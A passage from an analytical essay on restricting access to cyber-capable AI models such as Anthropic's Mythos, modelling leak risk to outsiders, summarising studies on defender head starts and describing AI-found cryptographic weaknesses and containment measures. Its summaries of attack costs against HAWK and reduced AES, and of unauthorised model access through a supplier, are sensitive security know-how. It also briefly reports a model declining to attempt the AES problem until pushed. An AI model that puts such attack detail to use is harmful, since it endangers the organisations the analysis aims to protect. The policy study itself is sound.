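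The estimate is probably too low for Glasswing. Microsoft may have missed some leaks, and the membership count of 81 comes from a single date. MAPP members also hold secret details for only part of each month, because the details lose most of their value once customers install the fix. A Glasswing member has access to the model all year and may hold a long list of unfixed flaws. However, most Glasswing members want to protect their own software and have less to gain from passing on what they find.

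### How many outsiders a leak exposes

A larger group is more likely to leak, but it also leaves fewer organisations outside to suffer from the leak. A constructed example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose N organisations are equally exposed to attack, n of them become members, and membership protects them completely. None of their repairs helps anyone else, and a leak from any member exposes every outsider. The expected number of exposed organisations (the average over many repetitions) is the chance of a leak multiplied by the number of outsiders:

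(1 − e^(−pnT))(N − n)

If attackers can also replicate the capability at a rate of r per year, the rates add:

(1 − e^(−(r + pn)T))(N − n)

The table shows the results after one year for 10,000 organisations, with p at 0.5% and r at either zero or 1.5 a year, the rate used earlier for replication. All of these inputs are invented.

| Members | Exposed organisations, leaks only | Exposed organisations, leaks and replication |
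|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7,800 |
| 50 | 2,200 | 8,200 |
| 200 | 6,200 | 9,000 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Without replication, the first member removes one organisation from danger but gives the other 9,999 a 0.5% chance of exposure, which adds about 50 to the expected number exposed. By the time the group has 2,000 members, a leak is almost certain. Another member barely raises the risk, so admitting one leaves one fewer organisation exposed. The expected number exposed peaks at about 9,000, when the group has roughly 770 members. A group of moderate size can therefore do more harm to outsiders than a very small or very large one.

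Fast replication makes leaks matter less. At 1.5 replications a year, attackers would probably get the capability within the year anyway, and the first member adds only about ten exposed organisations instead of 50. Going from no members to 200 raises the number of exposed organisations by 1,200, compared with 6,200 when leaks are the only route.

The total falls from 9,000 to 8,000 because 1,800 fewer organisations are outside the group, and only those newly admitted organisations benefit. A hospital that is still outside faces a higher risk with 2,000 members than with 200, because the capability is more likely to leak.

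The totals also don't account for how long organisations are exposed. With 2,000 members and replication, attackers get the capability after about a month on average, compared with eight months if there are no members. The combined exposure of all outsiders is about 4,800, 5,300, 6,200 and 7,300 years for the four group sizes in the table, which makes the group of 2,000 the worst by this measure.

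Not every leak will reach someone who would use it, either. If only one in five does, the effective p is 0.1%, and the figures for 200 members fall from 6,200 to 1,800 without replication and from 9,000 to 8,000 with it.

The example would need to change for biology, because joining the group doesn't make anyone immune to a virus. If members remain as exposed as everyone else, N − n becomes N, and the expected harm rises with every member admitted.

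### When repairs reach outsiders

In software, members' repairs also protect some outsiders, as Mozilla's fixes did when they reached Firefox users. If the repairs fully protect a share of outsiders before attackers get the capability, the expected number exposed falls by the same share. With replication at 1.5 a year, a group of 200 members would have to protect about 14% of outsiders to bring that number below the 7,800 exposed when there are no members, and a group of 50 would have to protect about 6%.

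When leaks are the only route, the total is zero if the developer admits nobody and does not leak the capability itself. If it admits members, any share below 100% leaves the total above zero. A restricted group is therefore easier to justify, from an outsider's point of view, when rivals are close behind.

These shares are harder to reach than they look, because "fully" is a strict condition. A hospital runs many programs, and an attacker may need a flaw in only one of them. By November, maintainers had fixed just 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software.

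The order in which a developer admits members matters too. Suppose it first admits the 50 most important suppliers, whose repairs protect half of all outsiders. The next 150 members raise the share of outsiders protected to 60%, and later members protect only themselves.

| Members | Exposed organisations, leaks only | Exposed organisations, leaks and replication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7,800 |
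| 50 | 1,100 | 4,100 |
| 200 | 2,500 | 3,600 |
| 2,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

With fast replication, the first 50 members now provide most of the benefit and cut the number exposed by almost half. If the developer had started with 50 organisations whose repairs helped nobody else, the number would have risen to 8,200. Further expansion helps a little, with the next 150 members helping mainly because their repairs protect more outsiders, and later members helping only by protecting themselves. Without replication, each expansion makes the total worse, even with well-chosen members.

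Anthropic's preference for members whose code affects more than 100 million people follows the same logic. Microsoft goes further by making protection of others a condition of staying in MAPP. A member has to build protections for its customers and report, 30 days after each monthly release, which flaws it has covered. Microsoft can suspend or expel a company that receives the early warnings but doesn't protect its customers.

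## Does restriction leave outsiders better or worse off?

A restricted group protects the hospital when members repair its software, and endangers it when a member leaks. There is an argument that restriction raises the stakes for outsiders overall:

1. Outsiders cannot use the capability to protect themselves.
2. Members' repairs do not cover all of the outsiders' systems.
3. Attackers eventually obtain the capability.
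4. Attackers then act faster than outsiders can repair their systems.

If all four claims are true, outsiders will face much stronger attackers as soon as the restriction fails, with many flaws still unfixed and no experience of using such a tool. All four are partly true, but there is a serious objection to each.

### How well outsiders can protect themselves

Even some important defenders had to wait for access. CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian government networks, got full use of Mythos Preview only in June, two months after the launch (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). The same month, security leaders called on the US government to lift its export controls on models of this class, arguing that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class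 models*). A whole country can be in the hospital's position. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, discusses a country whose adversaries attack with frontier models while its own defenders can't use them because of price, infrastructure or another state's export decision.

However, outsiders have other tools. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. It added that Glasswing had prompted many other organisations to check their own code with these models. If public models can find most of the flaws, outsiders lose little by not having Mythos.

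The best evidence on how much outsiders lose comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which counted the flaws that software companies disclosed before and after Glasswing began. It compared 13 members (the launch partners, Anthropic itself and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the members' disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. The rise was largest for the most severe flaws, so members weren't just publishing trivial bugs.

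The difference was much smaller, about 40%, and statistically less certain when Mosk compared members with 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not in the group at the launch. Those firms could use Anthropic's public models, which probably partly explains why the difference was smaller. The comparison stops in May because some of the firms may have joined in June, and members' disclosures were still climbing at that point. Access to the restricted model was clearly useful, but outsiders with good public models were much less disadvantaged than the headline figure suggests.

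A small hospital might gain little from access. It usually can't change the programs it runs, and *Sovereign by necessity?* describes frontier AI tools as unreliable, hard to validate and hard to build safely into working systems. The claim that outsiders can't protect themselves is therefore strongest for software companies and security teams outside the group. A hospital loses out mostly when one of those companies supplies its software.

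One way to estimate how much of the hospital's software members repair is to look at the flaws that attackers have used in the past. Mosk found 1,624 flaws, published between January 2024 and March 2026, that attackers had exploited by late October. Only 221 (14%) were in the products of the 13 members. Even if these companies had found and fixed all their own flaws in time, attackers would still have had the other 86%.

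That figure makes members' coverage look worse than it is. It leaves out about 190 other members, most of whose names are not public, and it counts a flaw in an obscure website plugin the same as one in Windows. By Mosk's figures, the 13 members account for about 39% of the flaws on CISA's own list of exploited flaws, which concentrates on those that matter to US government networks. Members also repair some open-source software that no member owns. Still, a hospital that relied on members alone would have large gaps in coverage.

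Independent researchers may fill some of them. Many make a living by finding flaws in large companies' products and claiming rewards. After Glasswing began, they had to compete with companies that were using Mythos themselves. Mosk estimated that a researcher who had previously worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. So members' access to Mythos led researchers who lacked it to pay more attention to outsiders' software.

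The effect helps outsiders, but probably not much, because most of these researchers find few flaws in any month. If the estimate holds for all 981 researchers who had worked mainly on members' code, they found roughly 28 extra flaws a month across thousands of other companies. The 13 members together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month in their own products. Mosk notes that researchers' reports to members were already declining before Glasswing, so part of the shift may have happened without it.

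### Whether attackers catch up and outrun repairs

In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now'*. By November anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, so attackers seem to catch up.

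A defender of restriction could accept this and reply that attackers are always catching up with an old model. By the time they had matched Mythos 5, members had Mythos 5.2. If members had used their months of exclusive access to Mythos 5 to fix the flaws it could find, a copy would be much less useful to a criminal in November than in June.

This reply holds only where someone has installed the patches. Maintainers had not yet fixed most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, so an old model still has many unpatched flaws to exploit.

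Attacks have not increased so far, according to Mosk, even though members publish twice as many flaws. An increase would be expected because attackers can now build an exploit from a published fix within hours, while many organisations take months to install the fix. The number of flaws in members' products that attackers exploited did not change noticeably relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The share exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds from its earlier level of 1.4%, relative to the Chinese firms, largely because attackers weren't using the additional flaws. The extra work did not slow repairs either. Security teams for several versions of Linux had no access to Mythos but still typically released a fix within a day of a flaw's publication.

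This is a good reason to doubt that more disclosure automatically leads to more attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens once attackers have the capability. The data end in late October, before anyone could download the model that matched Mythos 5, so they mostly describe the period when members were ahead. Mosk's counts are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise in attacks, and they do not show when users installed the fixes.

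The argument is most convincing for outsiders who run neglected software and install updates slowly, but it shows only that they are in danger. Whether restriction makes them worse off depends on what would have happened without it.

### Worse off than what?

Three comparisons are possible, and they give different answers for the hospital.

| Restriction compared with | What changes for the hospital | Is it worse off? |
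|---|---|---|
| Being a member | It lacks a tool that others have | Yes, if it could have used the tool |
| General release | Most attackers wait longer, but so do its suppliers outside the group | Probably not at first, unless the capability leaks |
| Nobody having the model | Members repair some of its software, but may leak the capability | Only if the danger from leaks exceeds the benefit of the repairs |

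Outsiders are at a disadvantage compared with members, but that doesn't necessarily leave them worse off than before. If a bank makes its own systems safer, a hospital is no less safe unless attackers switch from the bank to the hospital. Mosk's figures show no clear sign of such a shift among large companies. If attackers had moved from members to the 26 large firms outside the initial group, the number of exploited flaws in members' products should have fallen relative to the number in those firms' products. It did not, although the period was short and a small shift would have been hard to detect.

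**Compared with general release**, restriction delays attackers as well as defenders. On the day of an unrestricted release, a criminal gang could start searching the hospital's software for flaws, while the hospital would have to wait for its suppliers to find the same flaws, write fixes and send them out. In May Anthropic said it was not releasing Mythos-class models because no company yet had strong enough safeguards, and a release without them would make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Its later release of Fable, with its filter, mixes the two policies.

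**Compared with a world where nobody has the model**, restriction adds both the repairs and the possibility of a leak. This comparison is right if a developer could keep the capability from existing by not building it. Anthropic probably couldn't have done so in April, because OpenAI released a model of similar strength the same month. The comparison is more realistic for a capability that no rival is close to building, such as a new way to design viruses. Restriction looks worse in that case, because every leak creates a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

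People who disagree about restriction may therefore agree on the facts but make different comparisons. Someone who objects that the hospital can't use Mythos is comparing the hospital with a member, which can. When Anthropic says that restriction protects the hospital, it is comparing restriction with general release.

### Whom does restriction delay?

The choice between restriction and general release depends largely on whom restriction delays. Commey's July 2026 paper models what happens when a developer withholds a model and outsiders look for an adequate substitute. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence services and organised criminals, find one at a rate of λ_S a year, and defenders outside the group find one at a rate of λ_D. Each rate combines every route to a substitute.

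Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. On average, attackers then wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. To compare the groups over a long period, Commey adds up the time that each spends with a substitute and counts later years for less than earlier ones. If d is the yearly rate at which future time loses value, a group with rate λ gets a total of:

λ / (d(λ + d))

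With d at 0.35, this comes to 2.09 years for attackers and 1.90 for defenders, so restriction favours attackers by about 0.18 years, or two months. The total always rises with λ, so restriction favours attackers in access time exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

It would be natural to conclude that the developer should release the model in that case, but this doesn't follow. Release gives the model to everyone who was still waiting for a substitute, including attackers. After t years of restriction, a group still has no substitute with probability e^(−λt), which is also how much release would add to its chance of having the capability. For one year, Commey's rates give these results:

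| Group | Has a substitute after a year of restriction | Added by release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders outside the group | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Nearly 100 percentage points |

Releasing a model helps defenders more than it helps intelligence services, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. These are people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble to find a substitute. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps attackers more because each one gets five times as much use out of the model as a defender does.

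Commey compares four policies by a single score that includes the benefits of wider use and the harm from attacks and from being unable to recall a published model. The score is calculated for 2,048 combinations of values for 13 uncertain inputs. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy scores best, first with the main ranges for the inputs and then with wider ones.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
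|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Give selected defenders a head start, then publish the weights with safeguards | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Keep access controlled | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The 43.6% in the first column is the share of combinations in which publishing with safeguards wins, not the chance that it is the best policy. The inputs are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on how far Commey lets them vary. Controlled access wins in only 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrower than the main ones, but in 32.3% when they are wider, although only the assumed ranges differ.

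Whether controlled access is the better option depends more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on the speed of sophisticated attackers. Controlled access is better in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter. Its share falls from 25.3% when sophisticated attackers are in the slowest quarter to 12.9% when they are in the fastest. A debate that concentrates on how soon China will catch up may therefore miss the more important question of how many less capable people would misuse a public model.

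Commey's policies also don't exactly match what the AI companies have done. "Controlled access" covers any model that stays under its provider's control. It could therefore describe both Mythos, which the hospital may be unable to get, and Fable, which it can buy, although the two are very different for an outsider.

Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute. Restriction then doesn't hinder that state but still withholds a tool from defenders. It can be justified only if it prevents enough misuse by other people, or enough lasting damage from publishing the weights, to make up for the lost defence. Even the argument that restriction stops opportunists is now weak for abilities that Mythos 5 shares with a model anyone can download. That argument remains stronger for whatever Mythos 5.2 can do that public models can't.

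### A race over each flaw

Landolt and colleagues' analysis, also published in July, looks more closely at how defenders use a model to protect users. In their game, a developer first decides how long to give a new model only to the defender. The defender and an attacker then race over up to three flaws, and each can try one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and publish a fix, which users take nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can also work backwards from a fix once it is out.

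The chance that a step succeeds depends on the model. For example, an attacker who has found a flaw has a 14% chance each week of building an exploit with Claude Opus 4.6, and 26% with Mythos Preview. The average time for a step is one divided by its weekly chance, so Landolt and colleagues' figures imply the following times for a single flaw, if the attacker doesn't use the published fix:

| Who has Mythos Preview (anyone else uses Opus 4.6) | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender publishes a fix after |
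|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Attacker only | 7.1 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

When both sides get Mythos Preview, both become faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. The attacker has fewer steps to complete, and Mythos Preview improves exploit building the most. Users still need nine weeks to install the fix, and no model in the game can shorten that time. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the fix comes out before the exploit is ready.

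The full game gives a similar result. Landolt and colleagues score each outcome by the damage to the defender, counting one point for a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw, plus a small amount for the defender's own work. The score is −13.79 when both sides use OpenAI's older GPT-4o. It improves very slightly to −13.22 when both use Mythos Preview, although attacks are more frequent. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6, the score improves to −9.47.

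Landolt and colleagues put the best exclusive period for Mythos Preview at 24 weeks, or 168 days. Counted from the launch of Glasswing, that would have lasted until 22 September. Anthropic released Fable, with its filter, after 63 days. The 168 days are not a reliable target, because the figure is for a race over two flaws and depends on how much delay costs the developer. With a single flaw, the best period is 12 weeks. The researchers had no data on the cost of delay and picked a value from the range in which neither immediate release nor a very long delay is best.

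The weekly chances of success are also uncertain because nobody has measured them. Landolt and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to estimate them in the roles of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert saw the same test results. Landolt and colleagues then varied the estimates by roughly as much as the experts disagreed, and some exclusive period remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on the models involved. However, five experts simulated by one AI model are likely to share its mistakes. Their disagreement therefore probably understates how wrong the estimates could be, and the 80% to 95% range probably overstates how robust the result is.

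The game has no leaks, which is a more important limitation for outsiders. The attacker never gets the new model from a member or a rival developer before the exclusive period ends, whereas the reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview began on the first day. The game also has only one defender, who always gets access first, so no player is in the hospital's position.

If the model leaked during the exclusive period, some outsiders would face the situation in the last row of the table. Suppose attackers get Mythos Preview while the company that makes the hospital's patient-record system has only Opus 4.6. The attackers would have an exploit about six weeks before the company published a fix, twice their lead under general release. This is the clearest case in which restriction could leave an outsider worse off than general release, though it applies only to software that no member checks.

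### The head start when members can leak

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a member is protected in time, which can be extended to include leaks. Let μ be the yearly rate at which a member gets its protection in place, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the exclusive period in years. The chance that the member is protected before attackers catch up and before the period ends is:

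μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction at the front is the member's chance of winning a race with no time limit. The rest is the chance that somebody finishes before the period ends. With Commey's illustrative values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, and a period of half a year, the member has a 60% chance of being protected in time.

A long exclusive period can achieve little if members are slow. In another of Commey's examples, members take two years on average to protect themselves and attackers take three months to find a substitute. A full year of exclusive access gives a member only an 11% chance of being ready first, and a longer period could not raise that above one in nine (11.1%).

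Commey explicitly leaves out leaks from the selected defenders. The following extension, which is not part of Commey's paper, adds them. If each of n members leaks at a rate of p a year, attackers can get the capability at a combined rate of λ + pn, and the chance becomes:

μ/(μ + λ + pn) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ + pn)τ))

Here λ must exclude leaks from members, or those leaks would count twice. The table keeps the same values and again uses an invented leak rate of 0.5% per member a year, so pn is 0.25 for 50 members and 1 for 200.

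| Members | Chance that a given member is protected in time | Members protected in time, on average | Average wait until attackers have the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, with no leaks | 60% | 60% of members | 12.6 months |
| 50 | 57% | 28 | 10 months |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 6.2 months |
| 2,000 | 19% | About 370 | 1.1 months |

Admitting more organisations protects more of them in total, but each addition slightly lowers existing members' chance of being protected. It also means that those still outside face attackers with the capability sooner. So existing members have a selfish reason to keep the group small, as well as the public-spirited one of preventing leaks.

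Faster repairs help more than longer exclusivity. With 200 members, doubling the exclusive period to a year raises a member's chance from 50% to 56%, and cutting the group to 50 members raises it to 57%. Doubling how fast members protect themselves raises it to 70% without removing anyone from the group. This supports the plan Anthropic announced in June to gradually shift its help from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches deployed.

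The same calculation is much less encouraging for biology. If developing and distributing a countermeasure to a new virus took five years on average, μ would be 0.2, and the chance of having it in place within a half-year head start would be about 8% even without leaks.

The hospital is less likely than a member to be protected before attackers get the capability, because it has to wait for a member to repair the flaw and then install the repair. Suppose installation takes another three months on average and the exclusive period has no fixed end. Without leaks, the hospital has a 59% chance of being protected from a given flaw in time, compared with 72% for the member that repairs it. With 200 members who can leak, the chances fall to 38% for the hospital and 56% for the member. The hospital's chance falls further because a leak can happen either before the repair is ready or while the hospital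 is waiting to install it. If no member repairs the software, the hospital gets no benefit from the restriction, and a leak can still give attackers the capability earlier.

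## The encryption weaknesses two AI companies found and withheld in 2026

When a member of Glasswing finds a flaw in the hospital's software, the hospital can at least wait for a patch. No single patch can fix the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026, because they are in the mathematics rather than in anyone's code. Almost everyone who uses the internet is therefore an outsider, and even the two companies have not finished protecting their own systems.

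When a patient logs in to the hospital's website, the browser and the server use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over an open line and to check that the server belongs to the hospital. They then encrypt the rest of the conversation with that key. Most public-key cryptography in use is either RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into primes, or elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different hard problem. Both methods assume their problem is hard, but nobody has proved it. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, September 2026) called such assumptions shaky and warned that AI might break them.

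### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December the White House's cyber office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement, which is on the NSA's website. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use", but that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. They did not name the companies or the algorithms.

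The NSA sounded more urgent in a separate notice to the operators of the government's most sensitive networks. It advised them to "immediately accelerate" the move to new encryption and called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The two messages are compatible because a weakness that is too expensive to exploit this year can still endanger a system that has to keep secrets for decades.

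Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but he too saw no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates they found the weaknesses, and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

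Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the government's warning. Bitcoin owners use elliptic-curve signatures to prove that coins are theirs. Within hours of the warning, four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure types of address. Traders knew no more about the weaknesses than other outsiders did, so the fall in price is evidence that they were afraid, not that anyone had a working attack.

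Reuters, citing two unnamed people, then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The agency was also reportedly considering security clearances for such work and a first look at significant findings. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

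### Which encryption is affected?

The public does not know which encryption algorithms are affected. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA wanted operators to remove that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Soghoian (2026) collects these claims in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and warns that they may or may not rest on inside knowledge.

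Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The best publicly known methods take about 2^128 steps to break a 256-bit curve, and lowering the exponent by one halves the work. An attack needing 2^100 steps would be 268 million times faster, so cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the attack would still take too much computing power to run. A government might be able to run an attack needing 2^70 steps. Nobody outside the group can tell which of these hypothetical cases is closer to the truth.

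VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is right, the weaknesses reduce the computing power an attack needs, but not yet enough to make it practical. The public record doesn't show whether the two companies found the same weakness, who else has learned of it, or whether the NSA already knew.

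### A weakness no supplier can patch

A thief would have to copy several terabytes to steal Mythos itself, but a mathematical method may fit into a few pages, and a specialist who understands it could explain it in a conversation. Nobody can revoke the method once it has leaked. Of the five kinds of leak, this would be a stolen finding, but it would lack the patch that eventually makes most stolen findings useless. Running the attack might still take an enormous amount of computing, in which case a leak would help governments first.

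A weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, even programs written without mistakes. The remedy is to replace the algorithm with post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that even a large quantum computer is not expected to solve quickly. Governments began the change because a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the new US standards don't share the weaknesses the two companies found.

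Both ends of a connection have to support the new method. The hospital may get part of the change through browser and cloud service updates, but it also has to deal with its scanners, remote-access system and links to laboratories and insurers. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA advises operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, modernise the systems that manage keys and certificates, and decide what to do about equipment they can't patch.

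Moving to new cryptography takes months at best. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. An executive order moved the US government's own deadline from 2035 to 2030. The NSA once estimated that new cryptography could take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells products for managing such moves, told Otto that critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff would find the move hardest.

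The new methods carry some risk too. On 30 November Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards. It said the research did not break them in practice, but that it had become "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Outside cryptographers found the work interesting but saw no threat to cryptography in use. NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Moving to them is still the better choice for the hospital, but it should buy systems that let it change algorithms again.

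### Recorded traffic stays exposed

Post-quantum encryption protects only what an organisation sends after switching to it. An eavesdropper can record the hospital's encrypted traffic today, including the exchange in which the two computers agree on a key, and store it until a way to break that exchange becomes available. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

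Suppose the hospital finishes its move in three years, and each patient record has to stay private for 20 years after the hospital sends it. The last record sent with the old encryption needs protection until year 23. An eavesdropper who has stored the traffic and learns how to break the encryption before then can read something that should still be private. Finishing in one year would expose far fewer new records, but would not protect those the eavesdropper has already stored.

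Modern connections normally run a new key exchange for each session, which limits the damage because an attacker may have to break every session separately. If one break costs $1 million, a minister's messages are a more likely target than an ordinary patient's. Recording traffic also doesn't help an attacker who wants to impersonate the hospital, because the risk of forgery largely ends once other computers stop accepting the old kind of signature.

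### The chance of a third discovery

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is evidence that another laboratory with a similar model could do the same. If both found the same weakness, any model of this strength could probably find it. If they found different ones, each may be harder to rediscover, but there are probably more to find.

The two discoveries aren't enough to calculate a rate, however, because neither the number of searches, including failed ones, nor the time each took is public. VandeHei reported that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent than the other two. If three laboratories searched and two succeeded, the standard 95% confidence interval for the chance that such a search succeeds would be very wide, from 9% to 99%.

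Even that calculation treats the searches as independent, but Anthropic and OpenAI build similar models, train them on much of the same published mathematics and hire from the same small pool of specialists. Their two successes may therefore be little better evidence than one about what a laboratory that works differently would find. The rediscovery rates for software flaws don't provide that evidence either, since they come from people searching programs for coding mistakes.

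One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models were only 90 days behind American ones. The relevant gap is probably longer, because the discoveries came from models the companies had not released. If a rival needed a year from December 2026 to catch up, Anthropic and OpenAI would already have moved their own systems if they kept to their plans, but the US government's 2030 deadline would still be about two years away. Many hospitals would presumably still be exposed.

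### Warning outsiders without helping rivals

Outsiders can't protect themselves from a weakness they haven't heard of, but warning them also shows rivals that a search will succeed. Anthropic had an easier decision in July, when it published two attacks found with Mythos Preview. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost of each at roughly $100,000.

One attack was on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. Mythos took about 60 hours to find a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. For the smallest version, the symmetry cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but their keys would have to double in size to restore the intended security.

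The other attack was on a shortened form of AES, the standard cipher that encrypts most traffic once two computers have agreed on a key. The full version of the cipher Anthropic attacked scrambles data in ten rounds, but the attack works only on the first seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks but requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible in practice.

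Neither attack affected a system in use, so Anthropic could publish its methods in full without putting anyone at risk. It gave HAWK's designers the details in June and announced the result on NIST's public mailing list when it published its report. Anthropic also asked how researchers should respond if a model found an attack with immediate real-world effects. The companies and the government may already have been discussing encryption in private by then, since those talks began in the summer, according to VandeHei.

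The July work also suggests how much a hint can help. At first the model made no serious attempt at the AES problem, because it judged an improvement impossible. It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. A rival that knows two companies have succeeded has good reason to persist in the same way.

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break the encryption people use. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, objects that the official warnings are vague. He argues that people panic without solid information, and that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline.

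Naming the algorithms would most help organisations that can't switch to post-quantum encryption quickly. Valsorda thinks RSA and a longer elliptic curve, P-384, might serve as a stopgap. A hospital with a scanner that can't run post-quantum software would like to know whether he is right, but it can't learn that from the official statements. Naming the algorithms would also narrow a rival's search, though this might not help the rival much. If the withheld weaknesses were as cheap to find as the July attacks, a government could search ten algorithms for about $1 million. They may have been far more expensive to find, in which case keeping the algorithms secret is more useful.

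Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. The companies have a commercial interest in continuing, and Goldwasser co-founded the company Duality Technologies, but the argument matches how cryptographers have long worked. It supports doing the research more than it supports keeping the results secret, since other cryptographers can't check or build on a result they haven't seen.

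Intelligence officials reportedly fear that China could steal the companies' work, so each new finding is one more thing that could leak. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. That is most of the lead if rivals really are 90 days behind. If they would need years to find the same weaknesses, a pause sets defenders back much less and leaves fewer dangerous findings to steal.

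## Ways to keep the capability inside the group

Developers, members and governments can make it harder for outsiders to take a restricted capability from the group, but no security measure can stop another laboratory from independently discovering what Anthropic and OpenAI discovered. Each measure blocks some kinds of leak and does little about others. These measures often burden defenders who have done nothing wrong.

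### Vetting members and their suppliers

Access to the hosted model and findings made with it are the only things that can leak from a member of the group. Developers vet members to prevent this. Anthropic uses identity checks and security requirements.

Nobody has published a comparison of leak rates in vetted and unvetted groups. Vetting works best if a few careless members cause most of the risk, and less well against a trusted person who decides to steal. Peter Williams ran the unit whose exploits he sold, so a background check would probably have cleared him. Microsoft expelled a member of its early-warning programme in 2012 and tightened its controls, but nine years later it suspected other members of leaking.

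The requirements also have to cover suppliers, since the reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview came through one. A developer can give each contractor a separate login that expires with the contract, and bar members from passing their access on to other companies.

A large bank can meet such requirements with the staff it already has. A small hospital might have to hire someone or pay a consultant. If it can't afford to, it stays outside the group, where a leak would do the most harm.

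### Hosted access and monitoring

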